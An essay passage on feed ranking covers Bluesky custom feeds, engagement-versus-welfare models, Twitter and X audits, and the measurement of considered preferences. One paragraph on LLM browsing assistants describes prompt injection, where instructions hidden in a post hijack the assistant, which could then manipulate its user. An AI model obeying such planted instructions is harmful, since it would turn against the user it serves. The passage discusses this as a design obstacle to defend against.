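Bluesky lets users choose a ranking that someone else has built. In *Bluesky and the AT Protocol* (2024), its developers object to opaque, centrally controlled algorithms that put engagement first, not to algorithms in general, and say they want an open marketplace of them. When a user opens a custom feed, Bluesky sends the user's identifier to the feed's own server, which returns a ranked list of posts. Bluesky puts no constraints on that list, according to *Paper Skygest* (2026), which describes a feed of academic papers. Bluesky goes much further than Facebook's chatbot because it lets an outsider set the whole objective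 instead of adding a term to it.

Zhou, Wang and Zhang (2026), in *Middleware for Feed Recommendation in Practice*, collected data on 88,302 of these feeds and interviewed 24 people who make them. The feeds are varied, and include ones for board games, children's illustration and news from vetted organisations, as well as an art feed that favours creators with few followers. But most feeds have hardly any audience. About 44 per cent had no likes, the median among the rest was 3, and only 121 had more than 1,000.

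The feeds had 1.3 million likes in total, and the researchers found 31.8 million active accounts on Bluesky. Even if every like came from a different account, only about 4 per cent of accounts would have liked a feed. Actual use could be higher, because people can read a feed without liking it and Bluesky does not publish who reads each feed.

Low use may partly reflect how Bluesky presents the feeds. One creator complained that new users see the same top feeds as two years ago, all in English. Another had sent thousands of messages telling people that custom feeds exist. Creators are also mostly unpaid. The owner of one of the largest news feeds estimated that it earned $2,000–3,000 from ads in a year, and gave about half of that away. Most feeds simply match keywords. One developer said Bluesky's own Discover feed has an advantage because it can use clicks and views that outsiders cannot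 see. Bluesky has since begun to share more of this data.

A personalised "For You" feed became the most liked custom feed on Bluesky as Zhou and colleagues were finishing their study. They see this as a sign that an open system can reproduce the kind of algorithm it was meant to replace. A defender of engagement metrics could say that people who were free to choose picked something close to what the large platforms already offer. Advocates of individual choice can answer that these users chose the feed themselves and can stop using it without leaving Bluesky or losing their contacts.

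Choosing a feed also means accepting its maker's judgment, so most users who choose one are choosing an editor. The owner of one medical feed considered posts about the bombing of hospitals medically relevant and allowed them, although some readers might take offence. Feed creators told Zhou and colleagues that they often act on feedback but make the final decision themselves.

### Moving ranking off the platform

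Fukuyama's filter is an example of middleware, an independent service that ranks or moderates content between a platform and its users. Schuster and Lazar like the idea but doubt that it will spread on the large platforms. A conventional recommender needs huge amounts of behavioural data, and platforms have no reason to give that data to a competitor. Sharing it with many small companies would also create privacy risks. Behaviour is also a poor guide to what people care about, so middleware trained on it would have the same problem as the platforms' own recommenders.

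Schuster and Lazar instead propose a language-model assistant that would browse platforms for the user. It would ask about the user's values rather than infer them from clicks, then read each post and decide whether it fits those values. A user could say, for instance, that they want to avoid infuriating posts unless the subject is really important, then rank a few examples to show what they mean by "important". Unlike the Bluesky tool MySky, this assistant would work across platforms.

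*Large Language Models, and LLM-Based Agents, Should Be Used* (Lazar, Thorburn and colleagues, 2024) develops the proposal and identifies four obstacles. The assistant would have to find candidate posts without a platform's central database, run cheaply enough, and model people's preferences reliably. It would also have to resist prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions to the assistant inside a post. Lazar and colleagues think none of these looks prohibitive. Prompt injection is especially serious because, as Schuster and Lazar warn, a hijacked assistant could manipulate its user more effectively than today's recommenders can.

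Schuster and Lazar expect users to pay for such assistants by subscription, which would remove the incentive to keep them scrolling. They leave open whether people would spend the time needed to train one. Anyone unwilling to pay for or train an assistant would still get the platform's default ranking.

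## Whether engagement tracks what people value

Most people leave the default feed as it is, so whether they see what they value depends largely on how well their engagement reflects it. Economists and computer scientists have worked out several ways a platform can misread engagement even if its only goal is to please its users. Other researchers have measured the gap between what users engage with and what they value on X, in one case while it was still Twitter.

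### A user with two selves

In *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022) compare a platform to the host of a party. A guest who has nearly emptied a bowl of potato chips may want more, or may hope the host will move the bowl away. A host who always refills the bowl that empties fastest will please guests who are eating salad, but may make things worse for those who can't stop eating chips.

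In their model, a user goes through a stream of posts or videos one at a time. The user has an impulsive self, which reacts only to the current item, and a reflective self, which thinks ahead. If an item appeals to the impulsive self, the user moves straight on to the next one. Otherwise the reflective self decides whether to stay. The model counts only the reflective self's benefit as the user's welfare. It has four quantities:

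- v is the average value of an item to the reflective self while it is still interested.
- W is the value of whatever else the user could have done in the time.
- q is the probability, after each item, that the reflective self wants to see more.
- p is the probability that an item hooks the impulsive self, which Kleinberg and colleagues call "moreishness".

A visit has two phases. In the first, the reflective self is still interested. This phase lasts for 1/(1 − q) items on average, and each item leaves the user better off by v − W. In the second, the reflective self has had enough, but the user carries on for as long as each new item hooks the impulsive self. This adds p/(1 − p) items on average, and each one costs the user W. Over the whole visit,

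Items viewed = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

Welfare = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

If welfare would be negative, the user's reflective self keeps them off the platform altogether. The table shows what happens as p rises when v is 2, W is 1 and q is 0.8.

| Moreishness (p) | Items viewed | Welfare |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 6 | 4 |
| 0.8 | 9 | 1 |
| 0.83 | 10 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 0 (user stays away) | 0 |

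The visit in the third row is 80 per cent longer than the one in the first, and the user gets 80 per cent less benefit from it. A platform that measured only the length of visits would record steady improvement until the user suddenly quit. This may be why some people delete accounts they have been using for hours a day.

The platform could also have lengthened the visit to nine items by finding material that stays interesting for longer. If p is 0 and q is 8/9, the user views nine items and gets a welfare of 9 instead of 1. The average length of the visit is the same in both cases, so the platform cannot use it to determine which kind of change it has made.

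Material that makes people want more is often more enjoyable too. Suppose v rises with p, so that v = 2 + 0.8p. Welfare then rises from 5 to 6 as p goes from 0 to 0.5, and falls after that. The number of items viewed keeps rising throughout, so engagement is a good guide to welfare only until p reaches 0.5.

The platform in this model has no advertisers and aims only to improve its users' welfare, so changing how platforms make money would not be enough to solve the problem. A charity whose browser extension re-ranked people's feeds by their own past clicks would make the same mistake.

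The model partly supports the argument that platforms should aim for retention, because the reflective self decides whether to visit at all. A user who keeps returning must be getting some benefit. But a user with a welfare of 1 returns just as a user with a welfare of 9 does, so return visits are weak evidence of how large the benefit is. The model also assumes that people accurately predict how much they will benefit from a visit. Someone who always expects to stay for ten minutes but always stays for an hour could keep returning to a platform that makes them worse off.

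People seem to respond differently to what tempts them and what they endorse. *Tailoring recommendation algorithms to ideal preferences makes users better off* compared recommendations based on what people actually wanted with recommendations based on what they ideally wanted. People were more likely to choose the first kind and enjoyed it more, but they felt the second kind was a better use of their time. They were also more willing to pay for a service that offered the second kind, and more inclined to use it again.

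### Clicks do not show how much someone cares

Engagement can mislead a platform even when people have no trouble with self-control, because a click counts the same whether the person mildly likes a video or loves it. *The Fault in Our Recommendations* (Besbes, Kanoria and Kumar, 2024) models this problem with a platform that repeatedly offers a user two items, from which the user picks one or neither. Popular items have modest value for everyone, while niche items have high value for a few fans and negative value for everyone else.

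Engagement can fall even when the average value to viewers rises. Suppose that a popular item is worth 1 to everybody, that a niche item is worth 19 to the one viewer in 20 who is a fan and −1 to the rest, and that choices vary somewhat at random. Viewers offered two popular items pick one of them 84 per cent of the time and get an average value of 1.9. If the platform replaces one with a niche item, a fan almost always picks something and gets an average value of 19, but the fan's engagement can't rise above 100 per cent, however much they love the item. The other viewers pick something only 76 per cent of the time. Across all viewers, engagement falls from 84 to 77 per cent, while average value rises from 1.9 to 2.3.

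Besbes and colleagues prove that a platform that maximises engagement never shows niche items if fans of those items are rare enough. They suggest offering everyone one item of each kind at first, then dropping the niche items for users who ignore them. A platform that values only present engagement would lose 10.6 per cent of its engagement by doing this. One that values engagement at each step 99 per cent as much as at the step before would lose 0.12 per cent, and its users would get 53 per cent more value.

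The 53 per cent gain depends heavily on the model's assumption that the rarer a niche item's fans are, the more each of them loves it. All of the gain goes to those fans. The platform's loss is more interesting, because the suggested method learns only from users' choices and never measures value directly. This supports the defenders of engagement metrics who want platforms to take a long view, and it counts against ranking every item by its chance of an immediate click.

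### How creators respond

Both models treat the available material as fixed, but creators adapt to what a platform rewards. In *Clickbait vs. Quality* (2024), Immorlica, Jagadeesan and Lucier model creators who can put effort into quality or into tricks such as clickbait. Both raise engagement, but tricks do so with less effort. Viewers benefit from quality, dislike tricks, and refuse to watch anything that would leave them worse off.

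Ranking by engagement can leave viewers worse off than recommending videos at random. Suppose that a video is worth 1 + quality − tricks to the viewer, that its engagement is quality + tricks, and that tricks take no money or effort to add. If the platform ranks by engagement, every creator adds tricks until viewers are barely willing to watch. A video with a quality of 0 then has a trick level of 1, a video with a quality of 2 has a trick level of 3, and both are worth 0 to the viewer. If the platform recommended videos at random, creators would have no reason to add tricks or quality, and each video would be worth 1.

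The general model has the same two features. Better material tends to contain more tricks, because a good video can include more of them without driving viewers away, and ranking by engagement can leave users worse off than random recommendations would. Immorlica and colleagues also found the first pattern in real tweets. In the model, making tricks more expensive can lower the average quality of what people watch, because good videos need plenty of tricks to compete and so become more expensive to make.

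The model assumes that viewers know what a video is worth to them before they watch it. Clickbait works because people can't tell, so the model is probably too optimistic about viewers' ability to protect themselves. Creators would also adapt to other objectives. If a large platform ranked videos by Tournesol's scores, some creators would start making videos that seemed worthy to Tournesol's contributors.

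### An audit of Twitter's ranking

*Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* measured the gap between engagement and what people value on Twitter. Smitha Milli, who led this audit, was also the first author of the paper on inferring value from notifications. Her team preregistered the study, recording its hypotheses and planned analysis in advance.

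In February 2023, 806 American Twitter users installed a browser extension that collected the first ten tweets the algorithm would have shown them. As a baseline, researchers also collected the ten newest tweets from the accounts each person followed, because someone who follows angry people will see angry tweets under any ranking. Participants then answered questions about all the tweets, mixed together in random order. Some took part several times, for a total of 1,730 sets of answers.

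The audit reports differences in standard deviations, based on how much the chronological timelines varied between users. Tweets that the algorithm chose expressed more anger than those in the chronological timeline, by 0.47 standard deviations, and more hostility towards the author's political opponents, by 0.24. Among political tweets alone, the difference in anger was 0.75. In the engagement timeline, 62 per cent of political tweets expressed anger and 44 per cent expressed hostility towards opponents, compared with 52 and 37 per cent in the chronological one. These figures come from readers' judgments, but the language model GPT-4 gave similar results on the same questions.

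The engagement timeline also made readers feel worse about their political opponents, by 0.17 standard deviations. The team had expected the timeline to make people happier and less angry, since platforms choose algorithms partly for their ability to keep users. Readers did report more happiness (0.12), but also more anger (0.27), anxiety (0.12) and sadness (0.09).

The survey asked users, for each tweet, whether they wanted to see tweets like it on Twitter. Overall they slightly preferred the algorithm's choices, saying yes to 65 per cent of them and to 63 per cent of the chronological tweets. But they preferred the chronological political tweets, saying yes to 60 per cent and no to 16 per cent, compared with 56 and 22 per cent for the political tweets the algorithm chose. Users' behaviour favoured the algorithm much more clearly than their answers did, since Twitter's own experiments had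 found that it made people spend more time on the site.

### Ranking the same tweets by stated preference

Milli's team then used the answers to build a third timeline. The team picked the ten tweets each user most wanted to see, out of the roughly 20 the user had rated, and broke ties at random. For a fourth timeline, the team used the same ratings but broke ties in favour of tweets without hostility towards the other side.

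| Average per timeline | Chronological | Engagement | Stated preference | Stated preference, hostile tweets lose ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anger expressed (0 to 4) | 0.35 | 0.55 | 0.40 | 0.34 |
| Tweets hostile to the other side | 8.5% | 11.6% | 9.3% | 5.4% |
| Reader's happiness (0 to 4) | 0.94 | 1.03 | 1.25 | 1.28 |
| Wanted by the reader (−1 to 1) | 0.51 | 0.53 | 0.89 | 0.90 |

The third and fourth timelines were bound to do better in the last row, because the team built them using the same ratings. The drop in anger and hostility is more informative, since nobody had asked users to avoid either.

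However, the third timeline was less hostile almost entirely because it contained fewer tweets attacking the reader's own side. Attacks on the other side were about as common as in the engagement timeline. The third timeline was also less partisan mainly because it contained fewer tweets from the other side. People apparently wanted less hostility towards their own side but did not mind it towards their opponents. The two timelines did not differ significantly in their effect on how people felt about those opponents.

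Giving people what they say they want may therefore show them more of their own side. Engagement ranking, by contrast, showed left-leaning users more of the other side. Right-leaning tweets made up 16 per cent of the political tweets in their engagement timelines, compared with 8 per cent in their chronological timelines. For right-leaning users, the share of left-leaning tweets was 21 per cent in both timelines.

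The fourth timeline largely avoided this problem. Users had said yes to nearly two-thirds of all the tweets, so many tweets tied for the last few places and the tie-breaking rule made a large difference. The rule reduced hostile tweets to below the chronological level without increasing the share from the reader's own side, and users wanted the resulting tweets just as much. When a user would be glad to see more posts than there is room for, a platform can choose among them for other people's benefit without overriding that user's preferences.

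Milli's team warns that it had only about 20 tweets per user to choose from, half of which Twitter had selected for engagement. People might welcome polite tweets from the other side, but the pool may have contained few. A platform chooses from thousands of posts and could probably find more. The audit also recorded each timeline at a single moment, so it could not show whether people's feelings about their opponents lasted. Testing that requires trials that change feeds for weeks or months.

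### Stated values and X's feed

In *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026) compared X's feed with people's general values instead of their opinions of particular posts. In September and October 2024, they recruited 715 American users of X, chosen to match the population by ethnicity, gender and party. Participants completed a survey based on a widely used list of 19 basic human values, such as tradition, security, caring for others and protecting nature.

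A language model then labelled the values expressed in posts from the accounts each person followed. The researchers estimated which values made a post more likely to appear in the algorithm's "For You" feed and compared the result with each person's own ranking of the values. The correlation between the two rankings would be 1 if they were identical and −1 if one was the reverse of the other.

The posts available from followed accounts matched people's values fairly well, with an average correlation of 0.30. The algorithm's selection from those posts had a correlation of −0.15, so it tended to favour values that people ranked lower. This correlation was more negative for Democrats than for Republicans.

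| Compared with users' own values | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| What the algorithm favoured | −0.23 | −0.04 |
| What users liked | 0.25 | 0.22 |
| What users reposted | 0.41 | 0.28 |
| What users replied to | −0.07 | 0.06 |

In a second, preregistered study, the correlation for what the algorithm favoured was −0.20 for Democrats and slightly positive, at 0.04, for Republicans.

Epstein and colleagues offer an explanation based on replies. People mostly like and repost things that fit their values, but they also reply to argue, and Democrats seemed to do this more with posts that conflicted with their values. In the code Twitter published in 2023, a predicted reply could count up to 27 times as much as a predicted like. If a Democrat argues with a post, the algorithm may therefore show them more similar posts, which lead to more arguments. Republicans were less exposed to this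 loop because the posts that got the most engagement across X mostly expressed values closer to theirs, so they more often replied to posts that fit their values.

Consistent with this account, the algorithm promoted posts about tradition, security and following rules, and demoted posts about caring for others and protecting nature. A separate experiment with nearly 5,000 users, described in Nature Asia's *Social sciences* (2026), found that turning on X's algorithm may make people's political opinions more conservative.

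The evidence about replies is limited, though. The 149 people in the engagement data took 961 actions, of which only about 65 (6.8 per cent) were replies. Epstein and colleagues say that their results are consistent with the proposed loop but that further research is needed to test whether it causes the difference.

A correlation of −0.15 is also weak, and it describes how the algorithm chose among posts from accounts people followed. It doesn't mean that most of what they saw offended their values. Likes and reposts, the large majority of actions, went mainly to posts that matched people's values, so Stanford's *How 'For You' feeds amplify outrage* goes beyond the data when it says that users are more likely to engage with content they disagree with.

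A feed can follow people's values more directly. *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* (2025) let users set a weight for each of the basic values and ranked posts by those weights. In experiments with 141 and 250 people, users built feeds that reflected the values they wanted and differed substantially from their engagement-ranked feeds. Epstein told Stanford that ranking by stated values could produce feeds that merely echo personal tastes. Milli's team found something similar with stated preferences.

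### How far the gap extends

Defenders of engagement metrics can reply that people answer surveys as the person they would like to be. This is a serious problem for the study of values, because someone may care most about nature but use X only to follow football, and a feed without nature posts would suit them. The reply is weaker against the Twitter audit, which asked people whether they wanted to see more tweets like a particular one. If participants had mainly been trying to look good, they would presumably have rejected attacks on their opponents as well as on their own side.

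Another reply is that both studies concern a single platform, and an unusual one. Elon Musk's tweets appeared 1,387 times in the audit's engagement timelines and 151 times in the chronological ones. The news site Platformer reported at the time that Twitter was artificially boosting them, which Musk denied. If the report was right, some of what the audit attributes to engagement ranking was due to that boosting. X has also changed since the 2024 study. Its former head of product, Nikita Bier, said that it had cut recommendations of "rage bait" by an order of magnitude, according to the Chinese news report *斯坦福大学研究：X平台算法会优先推送“煽动愤怒情绪”的内容，以提高用户互动率* (IT之家, 2026).

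The gap between engagement and what people value is probably larger on X than on platforms that rely on other signals, because X weights replies heavily. The survey experiments at Meta and Kuaishou improved ranking without hurting engagement, which would be hard to explain if engagement and value were usually opposed.

Defenders of engagement ranking can also point out that politics is a small part of most feeds. Even on Twitter, only about a quarter of the tweets in the audit were political, and about 30 per cent of timelines contained none. Judging from the audit's figures, users wanted roughly 68 per cent of the non-political tweets that the algorithm chose and 63 per cent of the chronological ones. The algorithm therefore did a reasonable job with most of the feed. But political posts matter out of proportion to their number, because they also affect people who never see them.

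Engagement seems to be a good proxy for what people value when they like or repost something, choose entertainment, follow a hobby, or can easily stop. It is a poor proxy when they reply in anger or cannot stop scrolling, and it doesn't capture how much a rare interest means to the few who have it. Platforms can tell these situations apart without surveying people about every post. Kleinberg and colleagues suggest collecting a small amount of extra data to learn which kinds of material are moreish. For instance, a platform could ask a few thousand users about their cookery and political videos, then give watch time less weight wherever it didn't match their answers. Milli's team also wants platforms to combine engagement with surveys rather than stop using it.

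## Whether people's considered preferences can be measured

Combining engagement metrics with surveys helps only if the surveys measure something better than engagement does, and researchers have not agreed on what that is. Khosrowi and Beck (2026) argue in *Like It or Not* that research on recommender systems has no coherent account of how preference, choice and welfare relate. A platform that adds survey responses to its ranking formula still has to decide which kind of preference to ask about.

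### Four answers about one video

Suppose a viewer called Irena stays up until midnight watching a 40-minute video claiming that her town's tap water is unsafe. She gives it five stars as it ends because it gripped her. The next morning she is tired and says it wasn't worth her time. A week later she says she has always wished she cared more about local affairs, and is glad that videos like this one have begun to interest her. She then spends a Saturday discussing the video with neighbours and a water engineer, who shows that the presenter mistook micrograms for milligrams, overstating the contamination a thousandfold. She now thinks YouTube should not recommend it to anyone.

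Irena said yes in her quick reaction, no when she later felt regret, yes in her higher-order preference and no in her deliberated judgment. Her answers did not steadily converge as she reflected more, partly because each was about something different. The regret was mostly about a late night, and she might not have felt it if she had watched at noon. The higher-order preference was about the subject, and the deliberated judgment was about accuracy.

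A recommender could respect most of this by showing Irena more local news, fewer long videos at midnight and not this video. Her judgment after deliberation is the best guide to whether it should recommend the video. She would give the engineer's explanation as her reason for withdrawing her five-star rating, whereas the rating gives her no reason to doubt the engineer. This reasoning does not extend to matters of taste, since a Saturday with a film scholar would not show that she had been wrong to enjoy a silly comedy.

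The idea of a higher-order preference owes much to Frankfurt's 1971 article "Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person". Frankfurt was most interested in second-order volitions, a specific kind of second-order desire, or desire about one's own desires. A person with a second-order volition wants a certain desire to move them to act. An actor preparing to play a gambler may want to feel the urge to bet without wanting to act on it, and so has a second-order desire but no such volition. A lecture handout from MIT OpenCourseWare (2019) contrasts two addicts who both want to take a drug and want not to take it. The unwilling addict wants to act on the desire to abstain. The other, whom Frankfurt calls a "wanton", does not care which desire he acts on. A course page from Pomona College explains that, for Frankfurt, people have free will when they act on the desires they want to act on, so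 the unwilling addict lacks it.

The two addicts may behave in exactly the same way, so a record of what they take would not tell them apart. Asking them might, but many people are probably wantons about much of their feed. Someone who has never wondered whether they want to like snooker will still answer a survey question about it, perhaps by making up a view on the spot.

### Errors in surveys

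The wording of a question affects how useful the answers are. The question in the Twitter audit, for example, left many tweets tied. In *Automating Automaticity*, Agan, Davenport and colleagues (2023) first reminded Facebook users that there were more posts than Facebook could show them, then asked them to rate each post from 1 (can skip) to 7 (definitely want to see). The reminder makes people consider whether each post deserves to take the place of another.

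People also use scales differently. Black participants in this study tended to give higher ratings, so the researchers adjusted each person's ratings relative to that person's average. This removes differences in how people use the scale, along with any real differences in how much they like their feeds overall.

Low response rates distort results when satisfied and dissatisfied people are not equally likely to answer. Suppose 10,000 people watch a video and 6,000 of them are satisfied. If 1 per cent of the satisfied viewers and 2 per cent of the others answer a survey, the platform gets 60 favourable answers and 80 unfavourable ones. Only 43 per cent of the answers are favourable, although 60 per cent of viewers were satisfied. Surveying a million viewers would produce the same wrong figure with a smaller margin of error, and weighting the answers by age or sex would not help if dissatisfaction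 itself makes people respond. *The MovieLens Beliefs Dataset*, which asked users of a film site about films they had not yet seen, had problems with both selective response and poor coverage of the available films.

More thoughtful answers are also harder to get. Schnabel, Ramos and Amershi point out in *Who doesn't like dinosaurs?* that collecting richer information about users' preferences takes more of their time and effort. A ten-minute questionnaire gives a platform more information than a star rating, but mostly about people who are willing to fill it in.

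Socially approved replies are harder to detect. Agan's team studied whether Facebook users preferred posts by friends of their own race, which few people would admit to, so the researchers did not tell participants that the study was about race. They asked 50 participants to guess its purpose, and none mentioned race. To hide such a preference, participants would also have had to keep a running count of their ratings for each group across as many as 60 posts. This design guards well against people hiding a racial preference, but it would not stop them from exaggerating their interest in posts they feel they should care about, such as one about a cousin's charity run, while sharing their screen with an interviewer.

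### Comparisons, response times and volition learning

Tournesol's comparisons avoid some of the problems with rating scales, but they assume that each video has a single value for a given contributor, whatever it is compared with. People's choices sometimes depend on which other options are available. *Learning (meta-)preferences*, a forum post, retells a story in which the philosopher Sidney Morgenbesser orders apple pie over blueberry, then switches to blueberry when he hears that there is also cherry.

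A contributor can also prefer video A to B, B to C and C to A, perhaps because they think about accuracy in one comparison and entertainment in the next. If they move the slider equally far each time, Tournesol's formula gives all three videos the same score, as if the contributor had no preference.

Tournesol's early data show that slider ratings are hard to interpret. Two contributors compared similar videos, but one kept the slider near the middle while the other often pushed it towards the ends. Hoang and colleagues attribute this to different rating styles. They may be right, but stronger opinions could produce the same ratings. The scores for reliability, clarity and resilience to backfiring also tended to rise and fall together. Clear videos may well be more reliable, but contributors may also rate a video they like higher on every criterion. In that case the scores partly reflect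 the quick reaction that Tournesol is trying to get beyond.

Hoang and colleagues call the task of identifying the more reliable judgments "volition learning", and hope that Tournesol's records of response times and slider movements will help. The records might show, for instance, that people who push the slider to one end, pause and then bring it halfway back have usually thought harder. A program could then give their judgments more weight.

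To learn this, the program needs examples of judgments known to be reliable, and timing alone cannot identify them. A contributor who pauses for thirty seconds may be thinking or may be distracted, and a doctor may recognise a false medical claim almost immediately. Tournesol could ask some contributors to repeat their comparisons a month later, or after reading a fact-check, and test whether timing or slider movements predicted which judgments they kept. This test would be imperfect, because some people may keep a judgment out of stubbornness.

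Hoang and colleagues also use "volition" for two different ideas, more reliable judgments and what people would prefer to prefer (their higher-order preferences). Someone who thinks hard about whether a vaccine video deserves a large audience carefully judges the video and its likely viewers, but does not say which desires they themselves would like to have. Volition learning from Tournesol's main question could therefore at best identify careful judgments, and learning higher-order preferences would require different questions.

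### Algorithms trained on quick and slow choices

If quick choices are worse evidence than slow ones, algorithms trained on them should make worse recommendations. Agan and colleagues tested this for one kind of error, favouring people from one's own group. In their model, the probability that a user clicks on a post is

P(click) = 1 / (1 + e^(−u(1 − b)))

where u is the post's value to the user. The bias b is zero for posts from the user's own group, and for other posts it is larger when the user chooses quickly. If u is 1, the user clicks on a post from their own group 73 per cent of the time. With a bias of 0.1 for slow choices and 0.3 for quick ones, they click on an equally valuable post from another group 71 per cent of the time when choosing slowly and 67 per cent when choosing quickly.

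In the laboratory version, participants chose four films from a pool of 42. Each film came with a real review and the name of an invented recommender, which suggested a race and gender. The researchers assigned the names at random. They told some participants they had only five minutes and showed them a clock counting down in milliseconds. They told the others they had fifteen minutes, which was plenty, and showed them a clock counting in minutes. They then trained one algorithm on the rushed choices and another on the unrushed ones, and used both to rank films for the same set of other participants.

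| Advantage of films recommended by the participant's own group | Not rushed | Rushed |
|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1 (981 people): chance of being chosen | 1.4 points | 3.1 points |
| Experiment 1: places gained in the algorithm's ranking | about 1 | 2.7 |
| Experiment 2 (753 white men): chance of being chosen | 0.8 points | 0.5 points |
| Experiment 2: places gained in the algorithm's ranking | 1.9 | 3.3 |

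The first experiment fits the theory. In the second, people's choices showed no statistically significant bias in either condition, and the estimated bias was slightly lower for those in a hurry. The algorithms still favoured the participant's own group, and the algorithm trained on rushed choices did so more.

Agan and colleagues explain that an algorithm can magnify a small bias because it averages over everything missing from its data. Suppose that posts from a user's own group have click rates 1 percentage point higher on average. Click rates also vary with other features of the posts, with a standard deviation of 1 point for features in the algorithm's data and 5 points for features missing from it. If both kinds of variation are normally distributed, a random post from the user's own group has a higher click rate than a random post from another group 56 per cent of the time. But the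 algorithm ranks posts by predicted click rate, which leaves out the variation from missing features, and the post from the user's own group has the higher predicted rate 76 per cent of the time.

The same mechanism can magnify a chance difference. If rushed participants in one sample happened to pick a few more films recommended by their own group, an algorithm trained on that sample would favour the group consistently for everyone. The second experiment's rankings are therefore weak evidence that hurrying makes people more biased, though they are a reason to be wary of training algorithms on noisy data. Agan (2025), in *Automating Automaticity: Online Lab Experiments*, registered two larger experiments with 1,600 white men each, one of which cuts the rushed condition to a minute. According to the plan, they can reliably detect a difference between conditions of 2.1 points. The difference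 in the first experiment was 1.7, so the new ones could miss an effect of that size.

The researchers also audited Facebook, where they expected people to scroll through posts fairly automatically but to think more before adding a friend. A survey of 300 people supported this. Among 662 American users, the News Feed ranked posts by friends of the user's own race 1.19 places higher than posts by other friends when the user had rated the posts equally. Users' ratings did not favour either group. In India, where the audit compared Hindus and Muslims, the difference was 1.11 places. Friend suggestions, listed under "People You May Know", showed no detectable bias in either country.

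For 104 of the American users, the researchers could compare preferences, rankings and behaviour. Friends of the user's own race had written 44.7 per cent of the ten posts that users most wanted to see, 50.5 per cent of the first ten that Facebook showed them and 59.9 per cent of the ten they had most recently reacted to or commented on. This is what one would expect if the feed had learned from behaviour that was more biased than users' stated preferences.

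The contrast with suggested friends is less convincing. The researchers asked users how much they wanted to see each post, but for suggested friends they asked how familiar the person was, which is not a preference. Agan and colleagues also acknowledge that the two algorithms differ in many ways besides how carefully people make the choices behind them.

They propose two corrections. In one, a platform surveys a small sample of users, learns which kinds of posts people want more than their clicks suggest, and raises the predicted scores of all such posts. If people want a certain kind of post 6 points more often than they click on it, the platform adds 6 points. This needs few surveys, but any error in the answers affects the scores of millions of posts.

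The other correction compares two behaviours, one more automatic than the other, and extrapolates to what people would do if they deliberated. Suppose that users are 6 points less likely to pause on posts from another group and 4 points less likely to comment on them. If pausing contains twice as much unwanted bias as commenting, bias accounts for 2 of the 4 points in commenting and the users' real preference for the other 2. If pausing contains three times as much, bias accounts for 1 point and real preference for 3. The result depends on a ratio that can't be determined from the behaviour itself. Agan and colleagues suggest asking people how automatic each behaviour is, so this method also relies on surveys.

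### Deliberation in groups

Group deliberation can correct mistakes that people would miss by thinking alone. Irena could have thought about the water video for a month without noticing the error in the units. But the result depends on who takes part. If the organisers had invited the presenter instead of the engineer, she might have gone home more worried. Confident speakers can sway the others, and some people agree just to finish the meeting. Organisers could check how much these things affect the result by giving the same question to several groups with different experts. If the groups reached similar conclusions, the choice of experts would matter less.

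Deliberation also changes the preferences it is supposed to measure. According to Hoang and colleagues, participants in the food donation project felt that building models of their own views had improved their ethical judgment. That is a good outcome, but it means the models recorded views that people had partly formed during the project. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues, 2026) tests whether researchers can deliberately influence people to express preferences that better fit the mathematical model a system will use. RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, trains AI systems on people's judgments. Such influence could make the answers easier to learn from, but people who have learned to answer consistently will look reliable even if their answers are no closer to what they value.

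Joe Edelman, of the School for Social Design, wants a source of information about people's values that keeps much of the detail, wide applicability and democratic simplicity of revealed preference. Group deliberation falls well short of that because no group can discuss every post, but a group could check a sample of the judgments that a less laborious method produces.

### Preferences that recommendations have changed

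Even a perfect survey would measure preferences that years of recommendations had already influenced. Ashton and Franklin (2022), in *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences*, point out that when a system's predictions improve, the system may have learned about its users, the users may have changed by themselves, or the system may have made their behavior more predictable. The data alone are often not enough to tell which of these happened.

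A simple model shows the problem. Suppose that a viewer's interest in politics is 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 1, and that each week it moves 5 per cent of the way towards what the feed shows. If the feed shows only politics, the viewer's interest after 20 weeks is

1 − 0.6 × 0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.78.

If the feed shows no politics, it is 0.4 × 0.95²⁰, or about 0.14. Two viewers who started out identical would now sincerely give very different survey answers. A platform that ranked by those answers would keep giving each viewer the feed that had produced the difference.

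Lankireddy, Nair and Manjunath (2025), in *Influence of Recommender Systems on Users*, analyse a more general model in which people's preferences move towards what the system recommends, while the system treats them as fixed. Under some conditions the system still learns what the population prefers. But the more it recommends items already predicted to do well, rather than trying others, the more it can polarise people's preferences. This result comes from a model and doesn't show how fast real preferences move. Choosing may also change preferences. Hornsby and Love (2020), in *How decisions and the desire for coherency shape subjective preferences over time*, describe recent findings that people can come to prefer what they have chosen. A feed that puts an item first may therefore make people like it more by getting them to pick it.

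Collective judgment has this problem too. Tournesol's contributors mostly know YouTube's videos because YouTube recommended them, and years of watching may have shaped their sense of what a good video is.

### Whether higher-order preferences solve the problem

One technical remedy is to rank by the preferences a user would have had without the system. Another is to penalise the system for changing people more than random recommendations would. Ashton and Franklin object that both remedies treat welcome changes as damage. They give the example that one of them dislikes mushrooms but would like to enjoy them, and would be happy for a recommender to help. They argue that a system needs information about users' "meta-preferences", meaning preferences about their own preferences, to distinguish this kind of help from manipulation.

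People may also care how their preferences change. Someone may be glad to come to like opera by learning about it, but not because their feed stopped showing anything else. Ashton and Franklin therefore suggest that a recommender could predict how an item would change a user's preferences and ask for consent first, much as film classifications warn viewers about content. A warning before every video would be tiresome, and the effect of one video is probably too small to predict. Asking for consent to a few months of recommendations on a subject seems more practical.

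The thesis *What do you want to want?* simulated a control that lets users tell a recommender how they would like their preferences to change. The control moved the simulated users' preferences in the direction they wanted, but it made predictions less accurate and made both recommendations and preferences much more alike. The simulated users had higher-order preferences from the start, so the simulation could not test whether real people know theirs well enough to use such a control.

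The argument may also lead to a regress. If recommendations can change what people want, they can presumably change what people want to want. Three years of fitness videos might persuade someone that they ought to care more about their body. To judge whether that change was welcome, the system would need to know the person's preferences about their higher-order preferences, which recommendations could also change. Ashton and Franklin admit that a recommender could aim to change users' meta-preferences, and they place no limit on the number of levels of preference.

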